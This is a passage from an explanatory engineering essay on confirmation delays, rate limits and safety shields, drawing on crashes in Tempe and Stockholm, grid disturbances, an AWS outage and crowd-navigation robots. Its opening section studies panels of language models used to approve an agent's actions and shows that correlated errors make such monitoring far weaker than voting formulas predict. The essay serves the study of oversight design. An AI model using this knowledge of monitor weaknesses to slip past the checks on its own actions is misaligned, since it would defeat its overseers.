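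A few of the "errors" are debatable, because some of the sentence pairs were ambiguous and people disagreed about them too. But the nine models were still worth only 2.7 votes on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of annotators agreed, so ambiguity does not explain the result. In a separate test, in which the models chose the better of two responses, they were worth 2.0 votes.

Kohli's results suggest how well a block would work if it let an agent act only when every model approved. The nine models were unanimous on 319 pairs and right on 90.9% of those. Requiring unanimity therefore cut the error rate from about 32% for an average model to 9%, but it left 68% of the pairs undecided. If the models' errors had been independent, only about 0.02% of their unanimous answers would have been wrong, so unanimity is useful evidence but far weaker than the voting formulas predict.

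Majority voting helped even less in Kohli's tests. The panel scored 72.0%, against 71.8% for its best member, and on two similar datasets the best member clearly beat the panel. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026) reports that a majority of three models beat the best of the three in only about 10% of combinations. But a designer may not know beforehand which model will be best on a new task, and voting limits the damage from choosing a bad one, an advantage these comparisons don't measure. Models can differ widely in accuracy. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions and found accuracies from 57.7% to 90.5%.

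*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study and used answers from more than 350 models. In one set of 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. That baseline is somewhat too low, because some wrong options are more plausible than others and even unrelated models would tend to choose them.

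Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Better models may therefore lower m while raising β. If m fell from 10% to 1% and β rose from 30% to 60%, shared errors would still drop from 3% to 0.6%. The system would be safer mostly because each model was better, and voting would add less than before.

Some published figures overstate the dependence between models. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found a correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three models on 568 questions. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all the models, so even unrelated forecasts near 50% would produce strongly correlated errors. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) estimates that five models are equivalent to 1.6 independent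 evaluations, but its method also counts agreement on correct answers, so five perfect models would count as one evaluation.

Using models from different companies is not enough to make them independent. In Kohli's panel, the three most correlated pairs each combined models from different developers. Running a program against tests, reading a physical sensor or asking a person probably adds more than another model, although a person who has already seen the model's answer may repeat its mistake. Designers can measure how much the channels overlap by running them all on the same cases with known answers. Kohli recommends caution when the effective number of votes is less than half the number of models, and in the nine-model panel it was only 24%.

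## Delays and rate limits inside the control loop

A controller with only one sensor can still collect more evidence by waiting for further readings. The simplest confirmation delay is to act only after a set number of readings in a row, such as three, exceed the limit. If each reading is wrong once in 100 times, independently of the others, all three readings in a given run will be wrong only once in a million times. But the system then waits for three readings in every real emergency, even when the first leaves no doubt. A better rule would give strong evidence more weight, so that the system waits less when the readings are clear.

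### Weighing each reading

The statistician Abraham Wald developed such a rule during the Second World War, when the American armed forces wanted to inspect fewer items from each batch of supplies. His sequential test gives each reading a score, the log-likelihood ratio. This is the natural logarithm of how probable the reading is if there is a fault, divided by how probable it is if there is none. A positive score favours a fault and a negative score favours normal operation. The test runs as follows:

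1. Start with a total of zero.
2. Take a reading and add its score to the total.
3. If the total reaches an upper threshold, act. If it falls to a lower threshold, conclude that nothing is wrong.
4. Otherwise, take another reading.

Pauker and Kassirer's two-threshold rule for doctors has the same structure.

Suppose a sensor's readings average 0 in normal operation and 1 during a fault, and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. The score of a reading x is x − 0.5. To keep needless and missed actions to about 1% each, Wald's formulas set the thresholds at plus and minus ln 99, or about 4.6. Each reading from a faulty machine adds an average of 0.5 to the total score, so the test usually needs nine or ten readings. A test with a fixed number of readings would need 22 to be equally reliable.

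Wald's test assumes that the fault is either present from the start or absent throughout. A controller that watches a machine for years has to detect a fault that may begin at any moment. If it kept a single running total, months of normal readings would push the total far below zero, and a new fault would have to make up all that ground before it triggered anything. The CUSUM detector (short for "cumulative sum"), which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in the 1950s, avoids this by never letting the total fall below zero. *Quickest Change Detection in Adaptive Censoring Sensor Networks* (2015) gives the rule as

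cₖ = max(0, cₖ₋₁ + ℓₖ),

where ℓₖ is the score of the latest reading and cₖ is the new total. The system acts when the total passes a threshold h. In this invented example, the fault begins at the fifth reading and h is 4:

| Reading | Value | Score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.6 | −1.1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.1 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 6 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
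| 7 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| 8 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 3.4 |
| 9 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 4.5 (act) |

Without the resets, the total after the ninth reading would be 3.2, and the system would still be waiting.

### What a longer wait buys

Raising h makes false alarms rarer but detection slower. The average time between false alarms grows exponentially with h and is at least eʰ readings, according to *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019). The average detection delay grows only in proportion to h and is approximately h/D for large thresholds, where D is the average score of a reading once the fault is present (*Quickest Change Detection for Unnormalized Statistical Models*, 2023). D, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much information each reading carries.

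For bell-shaped readings, D is half the square of the shift in standard deviations. A shift of one standard deviation therefore gives 0.5 per reading. The table shows the approximate delay, in readings, for detectors tuned to shifts of three sizes:

| One false alarm in | Threshold h | Shift of 2 | Shift of 1 | Shift of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 readings | 9.2 | 5 | 18 | 74 |
| 1,000,000 readings | 13.8 | 7 | 28 | 111 |

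Making false alarms 100 times rarer delays detection of a one-unit shift by only about nine readings, but halving the shift makes detection four times slower. Halving the sensor noise cuts the delay to a quarter, because the shift caused by a fault is then twice as large relative to the noise.

Among all rules with at least a given average time between false alarms, CUSUM has the shortest average delay in the worst case (*Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection*, 2022). The table is slightly pessimistic because eʰ is a lower bound. For a one-unit shift, standard approximations suggest that a threshold of 9.2 would give about one false alarm in 60,000 readings.

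But these results require the designer to know how readings behave before and after a fault, and the readings to be independent. Readings taken close together often aren't. If a sensor takes 1,000 readings a second and a disturbance corrupts them for 50 milliseconds, CUSUM will count one error as 50 separate pieces of evidence. This is common-cause failure across time instead of across channels. Faster sampling doesn't fix it, so the wait has to be longer than the disturbance.

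### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo with Uber's automated driving system, and an employee sat in the driver's seat to supervise it. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last few seconds in NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

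| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What the system did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Radar detected the woman; the system classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Changed the classification to "other" |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Changed it back to vehicle |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternated between vehicle and "other" |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Changed to bicycle |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Changed to "other" and planned to steer around her |
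| 1.2 | 43.2 | Changed to bicycle, directly in the car's path; began "action suppression" |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Ended action suppression, sounded an alert and began to slow gently |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | Supervisor took the steering wheel |

The system had 4.4 seconds of evidence before it registered an emergency, but it used little of it because it discarded an object's tracking history whenever the classification changed. Without a history, it usually predicted that the object would stay where it was. CUSUM also resets to zero, but only when the readings favour the harmless explanation. The woman was moving towards the car's lane the whole time, whether the software labelled her a vehicle or a bicycle. The software also made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

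Action suppression was a confirmation delay. When avoiding a collision required very hard or very sudden braking, the system held back for one second while it checked the hazard and calculated another path, or until the supervisor took over. Uber said it added the delay because false alarms might otherwise cause extreme manoeuvres. This concern was reasonable, because a car that brakes hard without need may be hit from behind. In 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars in autonomous mode, another vehicle hit the test car from behind, although some of these collisions probably had causes other than unnecessary braking.

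In that second, the car travelled about 19 metres (61 feet), most of the roughly 22 metres it had left. The system did not alert the supervisor when the second began, even though the design relied on her to act. She had been looking down, and looked back at the road about one second before the impact.

However, removing the delay alone would probably have changed little. After the delay, the system could brake hard only if this would prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed gently. At 1.2 seconds before the impact, the car was already too close to stop within its braking limits, so without the delay it would have started the same gentle slowdown a second sooner. In terms of the decision threshold, Uber's rule amounted to setting M, the harm that acting would prevent, to zero whenever a collision was unavoidable, even though pedestrians are much more likely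 to survive being hit at 20 mph than at 39.

The system also had a rate limit on braking. Its deceleration could increase by at most 5 metres per second squared each second, so it needed 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum of 7. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that braking within this limit from 1.2 seconds before the impact would have reduced the collision speed from 39 mph to between 30 and 35 mph. Uber later raised the limit from 5 to 20, which would have reduced the collision speed to a little over 20 mph.

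Volvo's own emergency braking might have prevented the crash, but Uber had disabled it while Uber's own system was driving, because the two systems' radars were likely to interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements and found its system would have avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly.

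The NTSB named the supervisor's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors. It accepted that a brief suppression may be reasonable in a system still under development, where false alarms are expected. It mainly objected to combining the delay with not braking when braking could reduce the severity of a crash but not prevent it.

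Uber shortened the suppression period in stages and then removed it. It also let the car brake hard to reduce the severity of a crash, kept Volvo's emergency braking on and preserved an object's history when its classification changed. Uber reported no increase in false alarms. This is weak evidence that the delay had been unnecessary, because by then Uber was testing on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph, instead of 45.

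### The Blue Cut Fire

The system in Tempe delayed its response while the danger grew, whereas solar plants in California had shut down two years earlier because their equipment did not wait long enough before responding.

On 16 August 2016, the Blue Cut Fire caused a series of short circuits on high-voltage power lines east of Los Angeles. Protective equipment cleared the most serious one in about 42 milliseconds, as it should have, but solar plants across a wide area stopped supplying 1,178 megawatts even though the fault had not cut any of them off from the grid. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets reliability standards for the grid, investigated the event in its *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017).

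About 700 megawatts of the loss occurred because some inverters miscalculated the grid's frequency, which is normally 60 cycles per second (60 Hz). Inverters convert the direct current from solar panels into alternating current that keeps in step with the grid, and they calculate the grid's frequency from the motion of the voltage wave. The short circuit distorted the wave and made it jump forwards or backwards. Some inverters then calculated a frequency below 57 Hz, although the true frequency never fell below 59.867 Hz. Their settings disconnected them after 10 milliseconds below 57 Hz.

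One cycle lasts about 17 milliseconds, so these inverters acted on less than a full wave. The manufacturers had chosen this setting partly because NERC's standard listed an "instantaneous trip" at 57 Hz, which many of them misread as requiring the inverter to disconnect. NERC's investigators thought the standard should make clear that it permitted disconnection where necessary to protect equipment, but did not require it.

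Disconnecting is a safe state for one inverter, but not for the grid when hundreds of megawatts disconnect together. Losing generation lowers the frequency, and if it falls far enough, the grid automatically starts cutting off customers. A single disturbance had also caused false readings in inverters over a wide area at once, so having many inverters gave no protection.

To remedy this, the manufacturer and the grid operator agreed on a longer delay, so that the inverters would disconnect only after five seconds of low frequency or two seconds of high frequency. Five seconds is about 120 times as long as the short circuit lasted. The safe length of a delay depends on how much worse conditions can get during it. Five seconds would be far too long in a car, but the frequency of a large grid changes slowly because thousands of heavy generators turn in step with it.

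The rest of NERC's table for the western grid follows the same logic, requiring generators to stay connected for 180 seconds at 59.4 Hz, 30 seconds at 58.4, 7.5 seconds at 57.8 and 0.75 seconds at 57.3. The wait shortens as the deviation grows, as it does with CUSUM, where a larger deviation adds more to the score and so reaches the threshold sooner. This works only while a more extreme reading is stronger evidence of a real emergency. A fall of 3 Hz in 10 milliseconds is so implausible for a large grid that it is more likely to be a faulty measurement.

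The new delay did not address the other causes. About 450 megawatts dropped out because inverters stopped supplying current when the voltage fell below 90% of normal, and about 100 more tripped for reasons the manufacturers could not yet explain. NERC's *2023 Southwest UT Disturbance Report* describes another widespread loss of solar power, in Utah in April 2023, and warns that such losses during normally cleared faults remain a significant risk.

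### Hysteresis, dwell time and rate limits

A confirmation delay acts before the system changes state, but designers also need to stop the system from changing back too readily. If a thermostat turned a boiler on below 20°C and off above it, small fluctuations around 20°C would switch the boiler on and off continually. Hysteresis prevents this by using two thresholds. The boiler might come on at 19.5°C and go off at 20.5°C, staying in its current state between those temperatures. This reduces wear on the boiler but lets the room temperature vary by about a degree. The gap between the thresholds needs to be wider than the sensor noise, but widening it loosens control.

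A minimum dwell time limits rapid switching even when the signal swings across the whole hysteresis gap and hysteresis no longer helps. It makes the system stay in each new state for a set period, whatever the readings show. A refrigerator, for instance, may have to stay off for several minutes so that the pressure inside can even out before the compressor restarts. With a dwell time of five minutes, a device can change state no more than 12 times an hour.

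Dwell time also prevents a less obvious problem. A machine may switch between two controllers that are both stable when used alone but together make it unstable. This can happen because an error may grow for a short time after each switch before the controller brings it down. Suppose the error can grow to c times its size, but then shrinks at a rate a, so that after a time t it is at most c·e^(−at) times what it was at the switch. Rapid switching can repeat the growth without leaving time for the decline. If the system stays with each controller for a time τ, the error will be smaller at every switch provided that

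c·e^(−aτ) < 1, that is, τ > (ln c)/a.

With c = 3 and a = 0.5 per second, a dwell time of more than 2.2 seconds is enough.

A mistaken change also lasts for the full dwell time. In the Blue Cut Fire, the inverters that disconnected were set to reconnect only after checking for about five minutes that the grid was normal. Losing 700 megawatts for five minutes amounts to about 58 megawatt-hours. As well as making it harder for the inverters to disconnect, the manufacturer and grid operator agreed to shorten the five-minute wait to 150 seconds, which would halve the loss.

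A rate limit instead lets the system respond at once, but only gradually. If a valve can move no faster than 5% of its range each second, a false signal lasting a fifth of a second can shift it by only 1%. However, fully opening the valve in a real emergency will take 20 seconds. Rate limits are therefore best at filtering out brief, large errors, and they do the most harm when the system needs a large, urgent change, as in Tempe.

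Rate limits can also protect the surroundings from a change that is correct but abrupt. The inverters that stopped because of low voltage in the Blue Cut Fire returned to full output over about two minutes. After simulating much larger losses, however, NERC's task force concluded that inverters should restore their output within five seconds, because a slower return would leave the grid short of power for too long.

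### How delay causes oscillation

In the examples so far, the only drawback of a delay is the harm that occurs during the wait. A delay inside a feedback loop can be worse because it can make the controller's own corrections harmful.

Imagine a controller that tries to remove the whole error at every step. If the error is 1 and the controller has up-to-date information, the error becomes 0 at the next step and stays there. If its information is one step old, it goes on correcting an error that has already gone:

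1, 1, 0, −1, −1, 0, 1, 1, 0 …

The error now swings back and forth for ever. With information two steps old, the swings grow:

1, 1, 1, 0, −1, −2, −2, −1, 1, 3, 4, 3, 0, −4, −7 …

The corrections arrive after the error has changed sign, so they push it further in the wrong direction even though the measurements and arithmetic are correct. Removing only half of the observed error at each step would make the one-step case settle, but the controller would be slower to correct any error.

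Engineers calculate how much delay a loop can tolerate from two properties. The crossover frequency is the frequency at which an oscillation comes back the same size after one trip around the loop. The phase margin is the extra lag, measured as an angle, that would make the correction at that frequency reinforce the oscillation instead of opposing it. A delay of T seconds adds a lag of T times the frequency, so

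delay margin = phase margin ÷ crossover frequency,

with the phase margin in radians. A phase margin of 45 degrees is 0.785 radians. At a crossover frequency of 2 radians per second, the loop can tolerate an extra delay of 0.785/2, or about 0.39 seconds. At 10 radians per second, it can tolerate only 0.08 seconds.

A fast controller can therefore tolerate less delay than a slow one. A half-second confirmation delay would destabilize the slower of these two loops, even if the delay eliminated every false reading. Many protective systems avoid this problem because they act once and then stop, as a trip does when it shuts down a plant. The problem arises when a delay holds up continuous corrections, such as those that keep a vehicle upright or on course.

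Rate limits can have the same effect. Suppose a pilot moves a control stick back and forth faster than the aircraft's control surfaces can follow. When the pilot reverses the stick, the surface keeps moving towards the earlier position until the returning command meets it, so it lags behind the stick. For a smooth, regular motion, this lag is 38 degrees if the stick calls for twice the surface's maximum speed, and 45 degrees at about 2.2 times. The surface also moves less than the pilot asked, which changes the margin too, so these angles do not mark the exact point of instability. The problem appears suddenly because a rate limit adds no lag to gentle movements but may use up the whole phase margin during violent ones.

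### The Gripen crash

On 8 August 1993, the control surfaces of a JAS 39 Gripen, a Swedish fighter made by Saab, reached their maximum speed of movement during a flying display over central Stockholm. The Gripen is aerodynamically unstable, which makes it agile, and its computer has to move the control surfaces constantly to keep it flying. The pilot's commands move the same surfaces, so when those commands use all of the available speed, none is left for stabilising the aircraft.

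According to *Rapport ML 1993:3* (1993) by SHK, Sweden's accident investigation board, the pilot was coming out of a slow left turn at about 300 km/h. To level the wings, he briefly moved the stick fully right while pushing it forward. The aircraft rolled about 20 degrees too far. As he corrected this, the nose rose unexpectedly, and he pushed the stick forward again. The aircraft began to swing in roll and pitch. After two oscillations he pulled back on the stick, and the nose rose to a very steep angle at low speed. He ejected unhurt, and the aircraft fell on an island in the city. About 15 people on the ground reported injuries, most minor.

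Engineers call this a pilot-induced oscillation. The name is a little unfair to pilots, who react by reflex to an aircraft that is not responding as expected, and each correction contributes to the next swing. SHK observed that the pilot has then become a mere component of the control system and can stop the oscillation only by letting go of the stick, which is difficult to do 300 metres above a city.

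According to SHK's analysis, the basic flaw was that the pilot could enter commands faster than the control surfaces could carry them out. The Gripen had a small stick that the pilot could move quickly, and nothing signaled when the surfaces had reached their limit. In Saab's simulations, pilots had to work extremely hard to stay in control if the surfaces were at their maximum speed for more than about 2% of the time.

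The developers knew that the aircraft could go out of control in this way. They judged the margin sufficient because they did not expect any pilot to fly like that, so the pilots' manual did not mention the risk. The pilot had also exceeded the display's 20-degree limit on the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air, averaging 21.7 degrees in the turn. This left him less margin for error, but SHK attributed the crash, like that of a Gripen prototype in 1989, to defects in the control system.

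The aircraft had a warning for control surfaces that stayed at their maximum speed, but its designers had delayed all warnings by about one second because some sensors were giving false alarms. They had not analysed how the delay would affect each warning. A second may be harmless for a warning about a slow leak, but it is a long time for a pilot whose aircraft can go out of control within two swings.

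Engineers could not remove the rate limit, because the hydraulics that move the surfaces have their own maximum speed. Rundqwist and Ståhl-Gunnarsson (1996), engineers at Saab, explain that designers use software rate limits to keep the hydraulics from reaching that maximum. They note that control systems for unstable fighters like the Gripen typically have a phase margin of 45 degrees, which the lag from a saturated limiter can drastically reduce. They proposed a way to compensate for this lag while keeping the limit.

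The magazine Flight International later reported that Saab had flown new software with 11 filters. The filters restrict stick commands when the control surfaces approach their maximum speed, and remove the lag when the pilot suddenly reverses the stick. The surfaces still cannot move faster, but they start moving in the right direction sooner.

### A cap on removing servers

Automatic controllers in software services can also oscillate. On 19 and 20 October 2025, Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing capacity to other companies, had an outage that lasted more than 14 hours. AWS describes the outage in its *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*.

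The outage began when a program that updates internet addresses confirmed that its plan was newer than the one in use, but then took unusually long to apply it. In the meantime, another copy of the program installed an even newer plan, which the first copy then overwrote with its older one. A clean-up process deleted the older plan, and with it all the addresses for a major database service in the region. This was a race condition, like the one in the Therac-25's software.

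AWS restored the addresses within three hours, but other systems had trouble recovering. One had to renew its connections to a very large number of servers, and the attempts took so long that they expired before finishing. Each failure added more work to the queue. Engineers broke the cycle by limiting incoming work and restarting parts of the system. For several hours afterwards, customers who tried to start new servers often received an error message that they had exceeded a limit.

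The last stage involved load balancers, which distribute traffic among servers. They rely on regular health checks and stop sending traffic to any server that fails one. That morning, AWS was bringing new servers into service before their network settings had reached them, so checks could fail even when the equipment was healthy. As results alternated between failure and success, the system repeatedly removed servers and put them back. This switching overloaded the health-check system, which delayed its checks and triggered an automatic response that took more capacity out of service. Engineers disabled that response at 9:36 am so that healthy servers could return, and turned it back on at 2:09 pm.

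Hysteresis might have reduced the switching, for example by requiring several successful checks before a server returned. AWS instead announced a "velocity control mechanism", which limits how much capacity one load balancer can remove when failed health checks trigger this response. Unlike a confirmation delay, this limit restricts the damage from a false alarm without requiring the system to tell it from a real one.

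The limit also reduces the benefit of acting on a real alarm. Suppose a load balancer has 100 servers and can remove at most 20 of them. If the health checks wrongly fail 50 servers, the limit keeps 80 in service instead of 50. But if those 50 servers have really failed, 30 of the 80 still in use will be dead, and about 37% of new connections will go to a dead server until someone removes the rest.

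## Shields and backup controllers

The limit that AWS introduced reduces the damage from a bad command without checking the command. A shield checks the command by computing what it could lead to from the machine's current state, whereas an interlock checks a fixed list of conditions.

Shields are attractive because engineers cannot verify many modern controllers directly. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, explain that a critical system may have to fail less than once in a billion demands, which testing alone cannot establish. A thousand cars driving day and night would take about 114 years to accumulate a billion hours. For conventional software, engineers supplement testing with their understanding of how the program works. A neural network's behaviour depends on millions or billions of learned numbers, which nobody understands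 well enough to provide the same assurance. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore put little trust in the learned part and guard it with simpler components that engineers can verify.

### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha and his colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed an early version of this idea, the Simplex architecture, in the 1990s. It has three parts:

- The advanced controller does the job well, but nobody has verified it.
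- The safety controller is simple and verified, and usually does the job less well.
- The switching rule decides which of them controls the machine.

The designer first works out the recoverable states, from which the safety controller can always keep the machine out of danger. The advanced controller stays in charge only if the machine will still be in a recoverable state at the next check, whatever the advanced controller does before then. The proof of safety therefore requires assumptions only about what the machine can physically do, not about how the advanced controller works.

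Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle, and its safety controller brakes at 5 metres per second squared. A car at speed v with braking b needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop, which is 40 m here. If the rule for switching to the safety controller runs only every half-second, it must switch earlier than that, because the advanced controller might accelerate until the next check. At 2 metres per second squared, the car would cover about 10 m in that half-second, reach 21 metres per second and then need another 44 m to stop, so the rule must switch at about 54 m. Checking every tenth of a second reduces this to about 43 m.

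Returning control to the advanced controller calls for a wider margin, as with hysteresis in a thermostat.

Switching to a safety controller can be disruptive if all it does is stop the system. Bloomfield and Rushby describe how nuclear plants reduce this disruption with an intermediate layer, called a limitation system, that acts early to keep the reactor within safe limits while it runs. The verified shutdown system then has to act less often.

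### Computing a shield from a safety rule

A shield can correct a single action and leave the controller in charge. Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation*, describe the usual way to build one, which treats safety as a game between the controller and its surroundings:

1. The designer lists the possible states of the machine and its surroundings, specifies how each move changes them, and marks the unsafe states, such as collisions.
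2. An algorithm works backwards. It rules out every state in which some move by the surroundings leaves the controller no safe reply, and repeats this until there is nothing more to rule out.
3. In each remaining state, the shield permits every action that avoids the ruled-out states.
4. When the machine runs, the shield passes permitted actions unchanged and substitutes a permitted action for any other.

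The algorithm treats other road users as opponents trying to cause a crash. It doesn't require an estimate of how likely they are to do so, which would be hard to calibrate because such events are rare. But it must cover every combination of positions and speeds. For two cars approaching a crossing, Cano Córdoba and colleagues used 51 distances and 21 speeds per car, which makes about 1.15 million states. A third car would raise the total to about 1.2 billion.

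The researchers tested their shields in a driving simulator, using a driving program they had deliberately made reckless. The shields prevented every collision between cars in the scenarios tested. In the tests with pedestrians, rounding errors in the model occasionally left the shield with no permitted action. The car never broke the safety rule, but the proof did not cover those moments.

### Control barrier functions

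Distances and speeds vary continuously, so a designer may prefer a formula to a list of states. A control barrier function, h, measures how much safety margin is left. It is positive inside the safe region, zero at the edge and negative outside. For the car approaching an obstacle,

h = distance − v²/(2b).

The shield permits only actions that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where dh/dt is the rate at which the margin changes and α is a function that increases with h and equals zero when h does. The margin may shrink quickly while it is large, but only slowly when it is small, and not at all once it reaches zero. Among the actions that meet this condition, the shield chooses the one nearest to what the controller proposed.

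Let a be the car's acceleration, which is negative when it brakes. The distance shrinks at a rate of v and the stopping distance grows at va/b, so dh/dt = −v(1 + a/b). If α(h) = kh, the condition becomes

a ≤ b(kh/v − 1).

The table shows the highest acceleration the shield would permit at 20 metres per second, with k set at 0.5 per second, for two assumptions about the brakes:

| Distance to obstacle | Assumed braking of 5 m/s² | Assumed braking of 3 m/s² |
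|---|---|---|
| 100 m | +2.5 | −0.5 |
| 80 m | 0 | −2.0 |
| 60 m | −2.5 | none possible |
| 40 m | −5.0 | none possible |

At 80 m, with the stronger brakes, the shield replaces a proposal to accelerate at 1 with a command to hold the current speed, but passes a proposal to brake at 2 unchanged. A larger k would let the car keep its speed for longer and then make it brake harder. With k at 2, the shield would allow a steady speed until 50 m.

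If the shield assumes weaker brakes, the calculated stopping distance rises from 40 m to about 67 m, and the controller has fewer choices at every distance. With 60 m of clear road, the shield can no longer guarantee a stop, although a car with the stronger brakes would stop with 20 m to spare. The assumption also slows traffic, because the highest speed from which the shield can guarantee a stop within 50 m falls from about 22 metres per second to 17.

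The optimistic assumption is dangerous if it is wrong. Suppose the shield assumes the car can brake at 5 metres per second squared, but a wet road allows only 3. A car 40 m from the obstacle at 20 metres per second has h = 0, so the shield treats it as just able to stop. Even under full braking, it would hit the obstacle at about 12.6 metres per second, or 45 km/h.

Designers tend to be cautious. Cano Córdoba and colleagues deliberately underestimated braking and overestimated acceleration because their model could only approximate the simulated car. The car in their model brakes at 2 m/s², so it would need 100 m to stop from 20 m/s, which is the maximum distance from the crossing that the model covers.

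### Shielding with old information

Sensing and computation take time, so a shield always acts on slightly outdated information. If a vehicle is approaching a fixed obstacle at 20 metres per second, a half-second delay reduces its margin by 10 metres. If other people are moving, the shield must also allow for everything they might have done since the last observation and choose an action that is safe in every resulting state.

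Cano Córdoba and colleagues measured the effect of delay in a simple grid world, where a shielded robot collected treasures while a child chased it at random. As the delay rose from zero to three steps, the average number of treasures collected in 2,000 steps fell from 42.5 to 26.8, and the number of shield interventions rose from about 91 to 122. More than half of the drop in treasures came from the first step of delay. In the driving simulator, longer delays made the shield brake earlier, and it often switched on and off several times during one approach because the worst case it was designed to allow for did not happen.

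A probabilistic shield relaxes the worst-case requirement: it can permit an action if the chance of harm is small enough, but it then depends on accurate probabilities. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) applies such shields to simulated cars in a car park.

### The freezing robot problem

In a crowd, worst-case reasoning can rule out every movement. Suppose a robot assumes that each pedestrian might walk in any direction at 1.5 metres per second. After two seconds, a pedestrian could be anywhere in a circle of about 28 square metres. In a hall with one person for every 10 square metres, nearly three people, on average, could reach any given spot in that time. The robot cannot find a path that is certain to be clear, so it stops.

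Engineers call this the freezing robot problem. *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) points out that a feasible path typically exists when the robot freezes. People in a crowd make room for one another, but a planner that predicts each person's movement separately ignores this. Better sensors would not help much, because the uncertainty is about what people will do next. A guide robot that freezes leaves its user stranded in the crowd. *Beyond Omakase* (2025), a study of guide robots for blind people, describes freezing as a continuing problem for planners that put safety first.

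Several recent planners follow people instead of treating them only as obstacles. The robot in *Following Is All You Need* (2025) picks a pedestrian heading in its direction and switches to another if that person slows down. It travelled along a crowded 150 m university corridor, meeting more than 40 people, and passed through a narrow gate without getting stuck.

Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *HiCrowd*, trained a program to choose which group to follow, while a conventional short-range planner handled the steering. They compared it with the same short-range planner heading straight for the goal. In one test, simulated robots moved among replayed recordings of real pedestrians, who could not react to them:

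| | Following the crowd | Heading straight for the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Time steps spent frozen | 0.1% | 5.6% |
| Runs that ran out of time | 0% | 15% |
| Runs that ended in a collision | 12% | 9% |

Following the crowd eliminated the timeouts but produced slightly more collisions. On these figures, it is the better method only if a collision is less than five times as bad as a timeout. With 500 runs for each method, the difference in collisions could be due to chance. In a denser artificial crowd, following the crowd led to fewer collisions, in 1% of runs against 9% for the other method. Neither method had any collisions when the simulated pedestrians could react, so the safety of both depended heavily on people getting out of the way.

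Zhu and colleagues also ran 20 trials in a busy science museum and saw no collisions or freezing. This is encouraging, but no collisions in 20 trials is compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 14%. The robot moved only while a supervisor held its handle, and visitors may have made room for the supervisor.

Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal (2026), in *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash*, trained a planner for tighter spaces. Training penalised it for getting too close to people, but the penalty shrank as the crowd thickened so that avoiding contact did not outweigh making progress. With 21 simulated pedestrians in a 3 m by 3 m square, it reached its goal without a collision in 86.4% of runs. ORCA, a standard method that calculates collision-free speeds by assuming everyone helps to avoid a crash, did so in 74.8%, even with perfect information about everyone's position and speed. The learned planner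 spent less than 1% of its time frozen. Counting runs with collisions, it reached its goal at least 98% of the time, so in more than one run in ten it hit somebody on the way.

That planner also shows why a learned controller might need a guard. It considers only a limited number of the nearest people in detail. When the researchers removed this limit, its success rate stayed at 96.2% with 11 pedestrians but fell to 2% with 21, more than it had met in training. Tests with small crowds would have missed this failure. Yet a shield that assumed worst-case movements by 21 people in such a small space would probably never let the robot move.

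A robot can sometimes avoid the choice by staying out of the crowd. The planner in *Congestion-Aware Robot Tour Planning in Crowded Environments* (2026) predicts where people will gather and changes the robot's route accordingly. In a simulation of a museum in Turin, it produced shorter tours and fewer navigation failures than a simpler planner.

### When the fallback does harm

When something goes wrong, many self-driving cars pull over and stop out of traffic rather than freezing in place. The industry calls this state a minimal risk condition. Koopman (2024) notes in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that, despite the name, the term means only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, not necessarily to a minimum.

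On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the road and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Koopman reconstructs what followed from a law firm's report, which Cruise commissioned and filed with a Californian regulator (Cruise, 2024), and from an engineering analysis released with it. He advises readers to assume that both present the company as favourably as possible.

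| Seconds from impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −0.78 | The woman enters the taxi's lane, about 6.5 m ahead; braking now would have avoided her |
| −0.25 | The software commands braking and steering |
| 0 | The taxi hits her at 18.6 mph; the software records a side impact |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The taxi stops |
| 1.83 | The taxi starts to pull over, with the woman underneath |
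| Within 5 | Remote staff connect to the taxi's cameras |
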